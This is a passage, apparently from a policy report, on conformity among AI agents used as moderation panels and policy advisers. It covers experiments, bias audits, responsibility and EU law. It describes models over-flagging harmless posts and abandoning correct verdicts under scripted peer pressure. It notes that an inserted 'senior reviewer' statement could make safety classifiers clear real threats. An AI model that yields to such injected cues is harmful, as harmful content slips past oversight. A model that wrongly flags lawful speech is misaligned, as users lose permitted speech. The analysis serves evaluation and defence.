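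When five of six models are almost certain to flag an item, the panel will flag it whether or not their remaining errors are correlated, so the match between prediction and result does not prove that the models' errors were independent. Correlation did matter in the solo vote. The models tended to find the same items difficult, so the panel's 21.6 per cent was far above the 8.6 per cent expected from independent errors.

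### Pushes towards "unsafe" and towards "safe"

The models were much easier to push towards flagging an item than towards leaving it alone. On three datasets, Hu and Qu recorded each model's verdict while its peers stayed silent, then showed the model peers who all gave the opposite verdict. The models switched in 75.3 per cent of cases when the peers said "unsafe" and in 16.8 per cent when the peers said "safe".

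Two models account for part of this gap. With silent peers, OLMo called every item in these datasets unsafe, and Gemma called nearly all of them unsafe. These two models made up 44 per cent of the cases in which peers pushed towards "safe", and neither ever switched. The other four models switched to "safe" in about 30 per cent of their cases. Most of those switches came from Qwen2.5 7B, which followed its peers towards both "safe" and "unsafe".

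Resisting a push towards "safe" was also often correct, since about half the items were harmful and the models rarely missed those when peers gave no opinion. Most pushes towards "unsafe" were wrong, but the models followed three-quarters of them. Developers' efforts to make models cautious might explain the difference, though the experiment did not test this.

On harmful items, where the wrong message said "safe", voting prevented most of the increase in misses. The average model's miss rate rose from 8.2 to 22.1 per cent, but the panel's rose only from 6.3 to 7.7 per cent. Too few models changed their verdicts on the same item to overturn the majority.

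### Newer models and attempts at repair

Hu and Qu gave the same test to four proprietary OpenAI models, using about 40 harmless items from each of three datasets. The table shows how often each model changed a correct "safe" verdict after six peer verdicts of "unsafe".

| Model | BeaverTails | XSTest | Ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 88% | 78% | 95% |
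| GPT-4.1 mini | 12% | 8% | 20% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 58% | 30% | 12% |

GPT-5.4 mini, a reasoning model from March 2026, was easier to sway than the older GPT-4.1 mini on two of the three datasets, so a newer model is not necessarily a safer choice for a panel. In the control with silent peers, all four models changed fewer than 10 per cent of their verdicts, so the damage done by this control may be limited to small open-weight models.

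Voting widens these differences. By the formula above, if six models each gave way independently on 20 per cent of harmless items, the panel would flag about 2 per cent of them. If each gave way on 58 per cent, it would flag about half.

Hu and Qu also tried to undo the effect on Qwen2.5 7B by asking a third time with an added instruction. Telling it to think independently restored 44 per cent of the changed verdicts. Telling it that it was accountable for the decision restored 28 per cent, and a general reminder to be vigilant restored 19 per cent. The ranking of these instructions varied between datasets and directions. A warning given in advance did better in the marketing test. Kapetanovic and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to disregard information about earlier reviews, and it then switched to the wrong label on 4.3 per cent of the messages it had otherwise judged correctly.

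The collapse to 100 per cent depends on conditions that a platform may seldom meet. The peers were scripted, unanimous and always wrong. The models had no written policy and were asked only whether the content was "unsafe or harmful". Many of the items were requests to chatbots, not posts. An agent with a detailed rule about quoted threats might be harder to sway about the nurse's post. The marketing test is closer to real moderation, and its smaller effect, 10.2 per cent from one wrong label, may be a better guide to the effect of an ordinary clerical error.

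### Whether removing too much is the safer mistake

Someone might accept all this and still prefer a panel that errs towards removal, because a threat that stays up may lead to an attack, while a platform can restore a harmless post within a day. If a missed threat is a hundred times as bad as a wrongful removal, a platform should be willing to remove many harmless posts to catch one more threat.

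This is a good argument for a lower threshold, but not for following a shared cue. A lower threshold first adds the unflagged posts that the model found most suspicious. The panel that saw the wrong message flagged everything, including the question about gutting a fish, so its flags no longer helped anyone find the dangerous items. Even among harmless items that a model had rated 0 out of 10 for severity when alone, 85.7 per cent were labelled "unsafe" after the message.

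Wrongful removals also add up quickly because most posts are harmless. Suppose 100 of 10,000 posts break the rules. A system that catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest will remove 99 harmless posts, so more than half of its removals will be mistakes. Many of those posts will be lawful speech, such as a joke, a news report or a nurse's account of her work. The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, treats such removals as a harm in their own right. *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, by the Board's co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, names fewer wrongful removals among the main benefits that better AI could bring.

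A right of appeal helps only if people use it and the next reviewer looks at the post afresh. A reviewer who sees a 6–0 vote may not look very hard. A platform might also use disagreement among models to decide which posts people should check. *Knowing When to Escalate* (2026), for example, uses disagreement among five agents to look for posts that divide human readers. If a shared cue makes all five agree, a post that should have gone to a person may never reach one.

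A platform also cannot count on a panel to err on the side of caution. In another test, Hu and Qu replaced the six peers with one "senior reviewer" who declared a harmful item safe. Qwen2.5 7B reversed 99.4 per cent of its correct verdicts and Llama 75.8 per cent. Gemma and Qwen2.5 32B each reversed about a third, and the other two models reversed none. Hu and Qu do not report the panel's verdicts. But if the models reversed their verdicts independently at these rates, the panel would clear about 44 per cent of the harmful items that all six had first caught, because three changed votes are enough to prevent a majority for flagging. Someone who could insert the senior reviewer's statement into a form could keep a real threat from being flagged.

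### When people disagree about the label

All these error rates depend on each post having a correct label. A platform's rules settle many cases, but people who read the same rule can still disagree about whether a joke is an insult. Liu and colleagues point out that moderation has no equivalent of a compiler, which checks whether computer code follows the rules of its language. They explain that policy makers at Meta first label a few hundred examples, which define the correct answers, and then train expert reviewers to label more.

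The usual way to settle a disagreement between reviewers is another vote. Meta estimates how many of its removals were correct by having people label a sample of them. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that two people may review the same item, with a third to break a tie. This protects against one person's mistake, but when reviewers truly disagree, the label may depend on who was working that day.

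If 40 per cent of trained reviewers would call a post abusive, the majority of a panel of three chosen at random will call it abusive about 35 per cent of the time. Whether a model that flags the post is judged right or wrong then depends on which reviewers were chosen. With 101 reviewers, the majority would almost always call the post acceptable, but about 40 per cent of them would still disagree. Adding votes makes it clearer what most reviewers think, but it doesn't show that the others misread the post.

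*Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) notes that such disagreements can leave training data inconsistent or ambiguous. Recording only the majority's answer hides them, because a post that reviewers cleared by two votes to one gets the same label as one that all three cleared. Models trained on those labels may agree with one another about a post that its reviewers disagreed about. *Knowing When to Escalate* avoids this by using a hate-speech dataset that keeps each person's rating. It measures how widely each post's ratings vary and treats the most disputed quarter as posts that a person should see.

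Models and people can also apply different standards of toxicity. In *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, labelled 1.25 million comments on news articles. It flagged 65.1 per cent of the comments that were toxic according to the human labels, and 18.8 per cent of the others. Toxic comments were rare, so these rates imply that nearly four in five of the comments it flagged were not toxic by the human standard. Some of these flags were surely mistakes, but others may reflect a stricter standard. If all the models on a panel shared that stricter standard, they would agree with one another but apply a rule that the platform had not chosen.

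Some researchers propose choosing whose judgement should count instead of averaging everyone's. The moderation system in *Improving Implicit Hate Speech Detection via a Community-Driven Multi-Agent Framework* (2026) consults agents that represent groups targeted by hate speech. These agents may recognise a coded insult that most readers would miss, which is a good reason not to let a general majority outvote them. But a language model helps construct the agents from retrieved information, so they may reflect the model's portrayal of a community more than its members' views. If one model plays every community, the agents could also agree because they share a model, which would be another case of monoculture.

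*Who Decides What Is Harmful?* (2026) describes a moderation system that judges whether a post is harmful to the particular person reading it. A manager agent examines the post and a profile of the user's sensitivities, chooses one to three expert agents, and writes part of each expert's instructions. This could work well for hiding a post from one reader, since others may still see it. It is less suitable for deciding whether to delete a post for everyone, because the platform would first have to choose whose sensitivities to use.

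The manager may also give the experts a shared cue. In the paper's example, the manager instructs a sociologist agent to look for "implicit othering and dehumanising comparisons". If it gave all three experts similar instructions about the nurse's post, they might all label the threat dehumanising and miss that she was quoting it.

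## Who bears the harm

Conformity among agents can hurt people who never deal with an agent. When a panel of agents wrongly removes a nurse's post warning about the job, other nurses lose that warning and will never know it existed.

### Harm and wrong

A decision harms a person if it leaves her worse off than she would otherwise have been. An institution wrongs her if it fails to give her something it owes her, such as a hearing.

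Suppose a council consults on a congestion charge. A dialysis patient asks for an exemption, but a sorting tool files her reply under "cost" and nobody reads it. The council then exempts dialysis patients anyway, because a hospital asked it to. The decision is right and does not harm her, but the council still wronged her by inviting her to reply and not reading what she wrote. The charge does harm a driver who pays it every week, but if the council weighed his objection fairly, it has not wronged him.

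An agent that drops an objection does not always wrong someone. The housing agent that dropped its point about the rent figures did not represent any resident. But if the objection would have prevented a bad rent cap, the tenants and landlords who have to live with the cap have a complaint.

### What people lose, and whether they can tell

When a panel of AI models removes people's posts, they lose an audience, and some lose an account they need for work. They usually notice the removal, but they cannot see whether, say, six models each assessed the post or five followed an earlier label, so they may not know what to challenge in an appeal. People targeted by a threat that the panel wrongly allows can see the threat, but they cannot see how the panel reached its decision either.

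People lose a chance to influence a decision when the advice leaves out their views or knowledge. The night-shift hospital staff would have to compare the agents' first drafts with the final memo to find out that the point about their buses had been dropped. A voter with an AI delegate can also lose out without noticing, as the minorities did in the parks budget, where the winner stayed the same. Ko and colleagues note that developers increasingly use agents as delegates, so an agent that gives in to its peers may be the only one deciding for the voter.

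Officials and voters who receive unanimous advice can no longer judge accurately how sure they should be. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness*, an explainer on groups of similar agents, cites a study of more than 350 language models. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer about 60 per cent of the time. On a question with four options, two models that picked wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time.

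The public also suffers when many institutions take the same advice. Suppose forty cities consult panels that all run on one model, and all forty introduce a flat congestion charge. No city tries a levy on office parking, so nobody learns whether it would have worked better. This harm is probably the hardest to notice, because the evidence that would reveal it never exists.

AI agents may also change a group's shared habits. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, people and agents played a description game in changing pairs until common expressions emerged. With few agents, the groups settled on the people's expressions. A moderate share of agents disrupted agreement. With a large share, the groups agreed again, but on the agents' expressions.

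### Tyranny of the majority

Alexis de Tocqueville, in *Democracy in America* (1835), and John Stuart Mill, in *On Liberty* (1859), both warned of a tyranny of the majority. A majority can use the law against a minority, but it can also use social pressure to make people give up an opinion. Mill thought this pressure was harder to escape than the law. He argued that silencing an opinion harms everyone, because the opinion may be wholly or partly true, and because people who never hear an accepted view challenged come to hold it without understanding the reasons for it.

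Mill's argument applies to the housing memo. Officials who have had to answer the objection about the rent figures understand their own policy better, even if the objection is unsound.

The idea fits moderation less well. Models that outvote another panel member are a majority of the panel only, and most of the platform's users might want the post to stay. In the parks budget case, most residents did want the playground, but they didn't pressure anyone. The idea would fit better if a crowd reported a post it disliked and the agents treated the number of reports as a reason to remove it.

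### Epistemic injustice

The philosopher Miranda Fricker developed the concept of epistemic injustice in *Epistemic Injustice* (2007) to describe wrongs done to people as knowers. In testimonial injustice, a hearer believes a speaker less than she deserves because of prejudice about her identity. One of Fricker's examples is the jury in *To Kill a Mockingbird* that disbelieves a black defendant. In hermeneutical injustice, a gap in a society's shared concepts leaves people unable to make sense of their experience or explain it to others. Women who suffered sexual harassment before it had a name were in this position.

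Conformity alone is neither of these, because the housing agents would have dropped the objection no matter who raised it. It would be testimonial injustice if agents gave a resident's report less weight because of the dialect she wrote in. The models that Soffer and colleagues tested did discount answers from the other group, although some of the group labels were meaningless. That could wrong a person if the discounted agent were passing on what she had said, but the experiment included no such person.

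Hermeneutical injustice is a better fit for some moderation errors. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, studied reclaimed slurs, which members of a targeted group use among themselves with pride or affection. When models explained their verdicts, they had a much larger vocabulary for what a slur does to its target than for what a community does with it. With the n-word, they seldom named the Black community unless the prompt drew attention to it. Adding more such models to a panel would not supply the missing idea. The fit is imperfect because Fricker meant concepts that a whole society lacks, whereas these speakers understand their own usage.

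### Being refused everywhere

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) describes the fear that an applicant could be locked out of a market because every employer uses the same algorithm. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, call this outcome homogenisation, and measure it as

H = (share of people whom every system fails) ÷ (share expected if the systems failed people independently)

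Suppose two platforms each wrongly suspend 10 per cent of their users. If the errors were unrelated, 1 per cent of the people who use both would lose both accounts. If 6 per cent lost both, that would be six times the expected rate, so H would be 6.

Bommasani and colleagues found that training systems on the same data reliably made them fail the same people more often than chance would predict. Building systems on the same underlying model had mixed effects, depending on how the researchers adapted it. They explain the harm using the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's view that people in a just society relate to one another as equals. On this view, a single rejection does not threaten that equality, but being shut out of every job or school does, because the person can no longer take part as an equal.

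Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that a shared algorithm need not exclude more people than different algorithms would. If three candidates apply to two firms that each hire one person, one candidate is left without a job whether the firms rank them alike or differently. They accept that different algorithms would help candidates if every firm hired anyone above a fixed score, but object that this assumes extra jobs.

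Their reply seems to fail for moderation, although their paper is mainly about hiring and applying it to moderation is an inference. A platform has no fixed number of places for posts and can remove everything above its threshold. A harmless post therefore has a better chance of staying up on at least one platform if platforms use different models.

When one AI system removes a post, the person who wrote it may currently be able to get a different verdict from another system. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes compared seven systems, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3, and found that what counted as hate speech depended fundamentally on the system used. According to a summary from the Annenberg School for Communication, the systems agreed more on statements about race, gender and sexual orientation than on those about education or class. Someone whose post about race is removed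 may therefore be less likely to get a different verdict elsewhere than someone whose post is about class.

### Whose speech systems flag by mistake

The best-known early measurement is in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019). The researchers trained a classifier on a widely used set of labelled tweets. It wrongly marked 46.3 per cent of inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0 per cent of those in white-aligned English. Some of the bias came from the people who had labelled the data. In a separate test, annotators who were told a tweet's likely dialect were less likely to say that an African American English tweet could offend someone.

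Later studies still find gaps, though they measure different things. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) found that toxic-bert, an older but widely used classifier, rated African American English 1.8 times as toxic, on average, as standard American English.

Chance and Chang tested eight systems based on language models on 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs. At least five members of the relevant community had labelled each post. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the systems' agreement with the community's majority ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 overall, and nearly every score for the n-word was below zero. One system, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed use, but its developers designed it mainly to check conversations with chatbots. Telling another, ShieldGemma, that reclaimed language was allowed lowered its average estimated probability of a violation by 13 percentage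 points for reclaimed uses and 6 points for real insults. The instruction therefore also weakened protection for the people the rule is meant to protect.

In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) compared three guardrails (models that check text for safety) from organisations on three continents. The table shows how often each guardrail flagged web sentences mentioning different groups. At least one simpler filter had already flagged each of these sentences.

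| Guardrail | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% |

Some of these flags were surely correct, so the differences in flagging do not measure differences in error. Two students who read a sample of 500 sentences would have kept 91.3 per cent of those the guardrails flagged, but the sample deliberately included many cases on which the systems disagreed. The sentences are about a group, and anyone may have written them, so the paper uses "epistemic injustice" more broadly than Fricker, who applies it to how people treat a speaker.

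Minorities are not always harmed most. In *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2024) divided the false-alarm rate for text about each group by the overall rate. On online comments and other short posts, OpenAI's moderation service wrongly flagged text about non-Christian religions 2.2 times as often as text in general. But the highest ratios for Llama Guard (2.3) and for Claude with Anthropic's moderation prompt (2.0) were for text about white people.

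A system that flags nothing in a language raises no false alarms in it, so counting only false alarms can also make a system seem to treat people fairly when it fails to protect them. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) tested five open systems in eleven languages on harmful and harmless messages. In 51 of the 55 pairings of system and language, the system was worse than a native speaker at telling the two kinds of message apart. More capable systems did better in nine languages but stayed near chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin letters, so the gap between the best-served and worst-served languages grew. In one system, the same language had the most false alarms and the most missed harm.

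### How a small gap could grow

These audits tested each system on its own, so they cannot show what happens when reviewers see one another's labels. In a hypothetical example of how that might work, two groups of speakers each write 1,000 harmless posts. A reviewer working alone flags 10 per cent of group A's posts and 14 per cent of group B's. Three reviewers judge each post in turn, and the platform removes it if at least two flag it.

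If the reviewers can see earlier labels, assume that one who sees a flag also flags the post 70 per cent of the time. One who sees no flag judges as if alone. For group A, there are two ways to reach a majority:

- The first reviewer flags the post, and at least one of the others follows: 0.10 × (1 − 0.3²) = 0.091
- The first does not, but the second does and the third follows: 0.90 × 0.10 × 0.70 = 0.063

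Together these remove 154 of group A's posts.

| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer alone | 100 | 140 | 40 |
| Three reviewers, labels hidden | 28 | 53 | 25 |
| Three reviewers, labels visible | 154 | 212 | 58 |
| Labels visible, flags on B's posts followed 80% of the time | 154 | 231 | 77 |

Showing the labels widens the gap between the groups' losses from 25 posts to 58, with group B losing more in both cases. It also lowers the ratio of group B's losses to group A's from 1.9 to 1.4. A platform that reported only the ratio could present the change as progress, although both groups lose far more posts when the labels are visible.

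The last row assumes that reviewers follow a flag more readily on group B's posts. This is plausible because Rajasekaran and Vasileiou found that models conform more when they already assign a high probability to the group's answer. The example also assumes that a "keep" label has no effect on later reviewers. If a first "keep" always decided the outcome, the gap would be 36 posts, still larger than with hidden labels.

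### Agents that gave up a national point of view

*Conformity, Confabulation, and Impersonation* (Baltaji, Hemmatian and Varshney, 2024) comes closest to a direct test of whose views disappear. The researchers had GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model now long outdated, play people of different nationalities in groups of five and gave them policy questions from international opinion surveys. Each agent answered privately, joined a debate and then answered privately again. Agents whose first answers did not match their country's were excluded.

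When one agent disagreed with the other four, it changed its answer after the debate in 53 per cent of cases. When two lone dissenters faced a majority of three, they changed their answers in 76 per cent of cases. Baltaji and colleagues conclude that agents' tendency to conform limits the benefit of including diverse personas.

Their figures also suggest that much of the change came from models failing to hold any position for long. Members of the majority of four changed their answers in 46 per cent of cases, and agents changed in 29 per cent even when all five had started out in agreement. Only about half of the lone dissenters who changed their answers adopted the group's answer. A city that used such agents to represent its immigrant communities would lose those communities' views whether the cause was conformity or instability, but hiding the agents' answers from one another would prevent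 only the changes caused by conformity.

No real person's opinion was at stake in the debates, and few studies directly measure who is harmed by conformity among agents. The moderation audits compare groups of speakers but leave out peers, while most of the conformity experiments do not compare the people affected. The claim that conformity worsens existing inequalities is therefore an inference from combining the two kinds of evidence. A direct test would have the same panel of agents label posts from several communities, with and without seeing each other's labels.

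### The comparison with human committees

Most agents would replace human committees, which also conform. The students in Asch's experiments followed a wrong majority more often than the models that Soffer and colleagues tested. An agent that conforms might still treat minorities better than the people it replaces.

In *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus*, Tak, Misu and colleagues (2026) compared human and agent groups more closely. They took 500 chats in which groups of usually about three people solved a logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule. They gave versions of the puzzle to groups of three agents, using four small open-weight models in eight combinations. The people and agents all answered alone before the discussion.

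| | People | Agents, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| Groups that scored below their best member's first answer | 47.8% | 21.7–41.2% |
| Members who started right and ended wrong | 19.6% | 12.2–78.7% |
| Members who started wrong and ended right | 27.1% | 20.6–54.5% |

Human groups did worse than their best member more often than any of the agent groups did. When three members gave three different answers and only one was right, 79 per cent of human groups did worse than that member had done alone, compared with 51 per cent of agent groups, though the human figure is based on only 56 groups. But the agents followed majorities more, settled earlier and were less likely to bring up a card that only one of them had picked. In the Music Lab replication, most models also followed popularity more than people had, although the human figures there were a rough benchmark.

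The objection therefore succeeds against the claim that agents silence minorities more than people do in each case. It is less convincing when the number of cases matters. The gap in the invented example is 58 posts per 1,000, so a platform that reviewed ten million harmless posts from each group would wrongly remove about 577,000 more from group B. Agents could do that before the first appeal reached a person, whereas a human team would work slowly enough for complaints to come in before it finished.

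Human committees also vary more from place to place. Bommasani and colleagues cite a study of American employers in which 21 per cent of firms accounted for 46 per cent of the racial bias in interview decisions. An applicant turned away by one of those firms could hope for a fairer decision elsewhere, but not if every firm used the same biased model.

Agents are easier to test and change than human committees. Hedden and Raghavan note that discrimination may be easier to find and remove when a single algorithm makes all the decisions. This depends on the system, since Chance and Chang could not adjust WildGuard or Llama Guard 3 through the prompt at all. Still, a city can run its agents with and without one another's answers as often as it likes, while it cannot make councillors forget what their colleagues said and decide again. A city that never runs this test has less excuse for missing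 the views its agents dropped than it would have with a human committee.

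## Responsibility and the rules proposed or in force

A city has little excuse for never testing how its agents answer with and without seeing one another's answers, but other parties could have run the test too. Suppose the housing office caps holiday lets, as its four agents recommended, and the objection they dropped proves right. Rents had risen because of the world's fair and fell again when it ended, so the cap costs two hundred owners part of their income and doesn't help tenants. The company that trained the language model, the company that built the panel, the housing office that used it and the director who signed the memo can each blame the others or the agents.

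### The problem of many hands

When many people contribute to a decision, it can be hard to say which of them is responsible. In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. He thought it wrong to blame only the person at the top, who may not have known, or only the organisation, which excuses individuals. On his account, an official is responsible for an outcome if her acts or omissions helped to cause it, unless she acted under compulsion or in unavoidable ignorance. In 1996, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum extended the problem to software and added that people may also use the computer as a scapegoat.

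Conformity makes it harder to say what caused an outcome. Suppose six models independently vote to remove the nurse's post, and removal needs four votes. The post would still have come down if any one of them had voted "keep", so no single vote made the difference. But if five models copied the first, a different first vote would have changed the result, so the usual test of cause singles out the only model that assessed the post without copying. That model made an ordinary mistake, and the design that let the others copy it was the worse fault.

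*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, gives three reasons why investigators may be unable to find the agent that caused a failure. The records may be incomplete, the decisive step may be hard to spot in complete records, or there may be no decisive step because many reasonable actions together caused the harm. Better records can solve only the first two problems. For the third, the report suggests deciding in advance which people will answer for the system, so that accountability does not depend on finding a culprit.

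### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than it deserves. In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick reported an experiment in which people monitored a simulated flight with an automated aid that was usually right. They missed events that the aid failed to point out, and they followed its wrong advice even when reliable instruments contradicted it. The housing director risks the first kind of error, because her memo does not mention the world's fair and so gives her no reason to check the year of the figures.

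Agreement among agents probably makes this worse. In Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment, people gave up correct answers more often when their AI advisers all agreed. If the housing agents conform, they remove the disagreement that might have made the director look more closely.

An official should approve 98 memos out of 100 if 98 are sound, so a high approval rate does not prove that she is biased. Reid and colleagues suggest planting known errors among the items awaiting approval and counting how many the reviewers catch. A city could adapt this by planting ten flawed memos that report a dissenting agent and ten similarly flawed memos that report full agreement. If the official caught eight of the first ten and three of the second, the city would have evidence that reported agreement was weakening her review.

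They also recommend limiting each reviewer's workload, giving reviewers real authority to stop or reverse what the agents do, and keeping some decisions for people to make. Officials who only approve memos may lose the skill to judge them.

### Who answers for the housing memo

The model's developer has the weakest connection to the memo. Its model may tend to follow a group, but the developer did not decide to show the agents one another's drafts and had never heard of the housing office. It could still have measured this tendency and published the result. Researchers had described conformity in language models by January 2025, so a developer that markets a model for use in groups has little excuse for not knowing about it. The developer owes its customers a warning but is probably not responsible for the cap.

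The company that built the panel chose the arrangement in which the objection disappeared. It could have tested the panel on old policy questions, first with the drafts hidden and then with them shared, and counted how many sound objections survived each time. If the housing office had asked for one clear recommendation, and had insisted on it after the company explained what the office would lose, the company would have a good defence.

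The housing office supplied the rent figures, and somebody there presumably knew when the world's fair had taken place. The office also decided how much time its staff had to check the advice. The owners have no contract with the software companies and cannot vote them out, so the office must answer to the owners regardless of who made the mistake. At a minimum, it should explain the decision and reconsider the cap. It can then pursue its own complaint against the builder.

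The director is the easiest to blame because her signature is on the memo. If she had the agents' first drafts and did not open them, she deserves some of the blame. But if she received only the final version and had twenty minutes to read it, she had little chance of finding an objection that appeared only in the earlier drafts. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". The director takes the blame for a system she had little control over, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash.

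On these facts, the builder is most at fault for the conformity, and the housing office is accountable for the decision. If the office's own staff had assembled the panel from a general-purpose model, the office would be responsible for both. None of this reduces the director's responsibility if she was careless, because several people can each be fully responsible for the same outcome.

AI agents cannot bear any of the responsibility for their advice. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that agents are not accountable for their actions, however much work an organisation hands over to them.

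### Two reports for the Australian government

That 2025 report, which Gradient Institute wrote with the Australian government's support, lists conformity bias as one of six ways a group of agents can fail even when one organisation controls them all. The other five are errors that pass from agent to agent, misunderstandings between agents, weaknesses that similar models share, failures to anticipate what other agents know or will do, and conflicts between agents' goals. Reid and colleagues warn that a group can grow confident in a claim that no member was confident about at first. They add that this can also happen in a vote if the agents can see one another's votes.

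An organisation can start by testing one agent with scripted peers, as BenchForm does. It can then run a whole group, vary how many peers agree, and record when agents abandon correct answers. It can also change the number of rounds, the speaking order or the voting rule to see whether the outcome depends on the procedure. It may also be able to tell from the logs whether anyone replied to the minority's points.

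In their example, a consulting firm's agents plan a product launch, and the whole group follows one agent that favours social media campaigns. A tester would program one agent to push a strategy, repeat this with other strategies, and have a language model count how often the other agents challenged the proposal and how often they only added to it. The same test on the housing panel might well have shown that its agents drop objections too easily. But counting challenges gives weaker evidence than comparing the agents' answers in a group with the answers they give alone, because an agent can voice an objection and still give way. In 2026, Reid and colleagues also warned that a model used as a judge may make the same errors as the agents it assesses.

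Some of the 2025 report's general advice suits advisory panels less well. The report recommends controlling what an agent can do rather than what it thinks, for example by requiring a person's approval before the agent transfers money. But the housing agents could only write text, and the director's approval was already the last safeguard.

The 2026 report treats conformity as one cause of false consensus and reliance on similar models as another. This is a useful change, because hiding the agents' answers from one another addresses only the first. It also sorts the available controls by who governs the agents:

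- **One organisation governs them all.** The housing panel belongs here. So does a moderation panel that uses models from three companies, provided that the platform runs every agent. The organisation can test the whole group and change any part of it.
- **Several organisations share a set of rules.** The voter's assistant might consult agents run by a water company, a consumer group and a newspaper on a platform that all of them have joined. None of them can inspect the others' agents. Reid and colleagues suggest that the shared rules require joint tests, and that the platform keep a record that no participant can secretly alter.
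- **Nobody governs the whole.** On the open internet, the assistant may not know who runs the agents it consults. One person could run all three and manufacture their agreement. The report's advice is to treat every unknown agent as possibly hostile.

Neither report is binding. The later one offers a range of controls and lets each organisation choose among them, so it would help a city that already wanted to check its AI agents for conformity but would not require other cities to do so.

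### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act attaches its heaviest duties to AI systems it classes as high-risk. It distinguishes the provider, which puts a system on the market or into service under its own name, from the deployer, which uses the system. In the housing case, the builder would be the provider and the housing office the deployer.

The European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the law as amended to July 2026, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Providers must enable overseers to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, remain aware of automation bias, and override and stop the system. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Deployers must also monitor the system, keep the logs under their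 control for at least six months, and tell people when a listed high-risk system helps to make decisions about them. Article 86 gives people significantly affected by some of these decisions a right to an explanation of the part the system played.

According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, these oversight duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products. The EU postponed them in July 2026 because, according to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), technical standards and national arrangements for checking systems were behind schedule.

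Annex III covers neither general policy advice nor ordinary content moderation, so the housing memo would remain outside the oversight rules even in 2028. The most relevant duty that does apply to the memo concerns staff training. The 2026 regulation weakened that duty by requiring organisations to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, rather than to ensure that it is sufficient.

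Advice on voting is more likely to count as high-risk. The list of high-risk uses covers systems intended to influence an election, a referendum or the way people vote, and the European Commission's *Recital 62* gives undue interference with the right to vote as a reason. The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* includes apps that compare a voter's views with the parties' positions and recommend the closest match. But the classification depends on a system's intended purpose, so a general assistant that a voter asks about a reservoir bond may not count as high-risk. EPD's *Guidelines on High Risk Ai systems* (2026) described the Commission's guidelines on classification as a draft in September, so what counts as high-risk may change.

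Where the oversight duties do apply, the overseer could detect conformity only if they could see more than the final answer. Suppose all four agents on a voter-advice panel recommend "yes". An overseer can understand that output perfectly and still not know that three of the agents followed the first. They could learn this from the logs if the logs included the answer each agent gave before seeing the others', but neither article requires this.

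Awareness of automation bias may not help much either. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act focuses on providers and does not deal adequately with design and context as causes of the bias. The housing director's twenty minutes are an example of such a context, because her employer sets her workload and the provider cannot change it.

Article 14 requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system before a deployer acts on it. These systems recognise people at a distance by features such as their faces. Police and border authorities may be exempt from this requirement. The Act has no similar rule for agents that check one another's work.

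Article 15 is more relevant to the problem of conformity. It requires providers of systems that continue to learn after release to reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. A similar risk arises when agents on a panel read one another's drafts. But the agents in most such panels do not learn from the exchange in any lasting way, so the rule probably does not cover them.

### Explanation and appeal under the Digital Services Act

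The EU's Digital Services Act already applies to moderation. When a platform removes a post for breaking the law or its own rules, it must normally give the post's author a statement of reasons. In it, the platform must set out the facts and the rule it relied on, disclose whether it used automated means, and explain how to challenge the decision. The author then has at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge. The platform may not decide her complaint by automated means alone, and qualified staff must supervise the decision. If she loses, she can take the dispute to a certified outside body, although its decision does not bind the platform. Someone who reported a threat that the platform left up can also complain. The smallest companies are exempt from the complaint rules.

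These rights are more useful to the nurse than the AI Act's oversight duties. She could explain that she was quoting the threat, and a person might restore her post. But the statement of reasons could be accurate and still omit that all six models had seen an earlier reviewer's verdict. The Act also allows the person who handles her complaint to see the panel's unanimous vote before forming an opinion.

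A successful complaint corrects the decision on one post but does not change the panel. The platform might find a pattern by comparing all the removals it had reversed, but many people never complain. Platforms must also publish indicators of how accurate their automated moderation is. If conformity caused many wrongful removals, the error rate should rise, provided the platform measures it honestly, but the rate would not reveal the cause.

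Under the Digital Services Act, platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU have wider duties once the Commission designates them. They must assess the risks their services pose to society at least once a year, including risks from their moderation systems, and pay for independent audits. An auditor could ask a platform to run its panel of AI agents with and without a shared cue, though the Act doesn't specifically require that test.

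### Rules for public bodies that use agents

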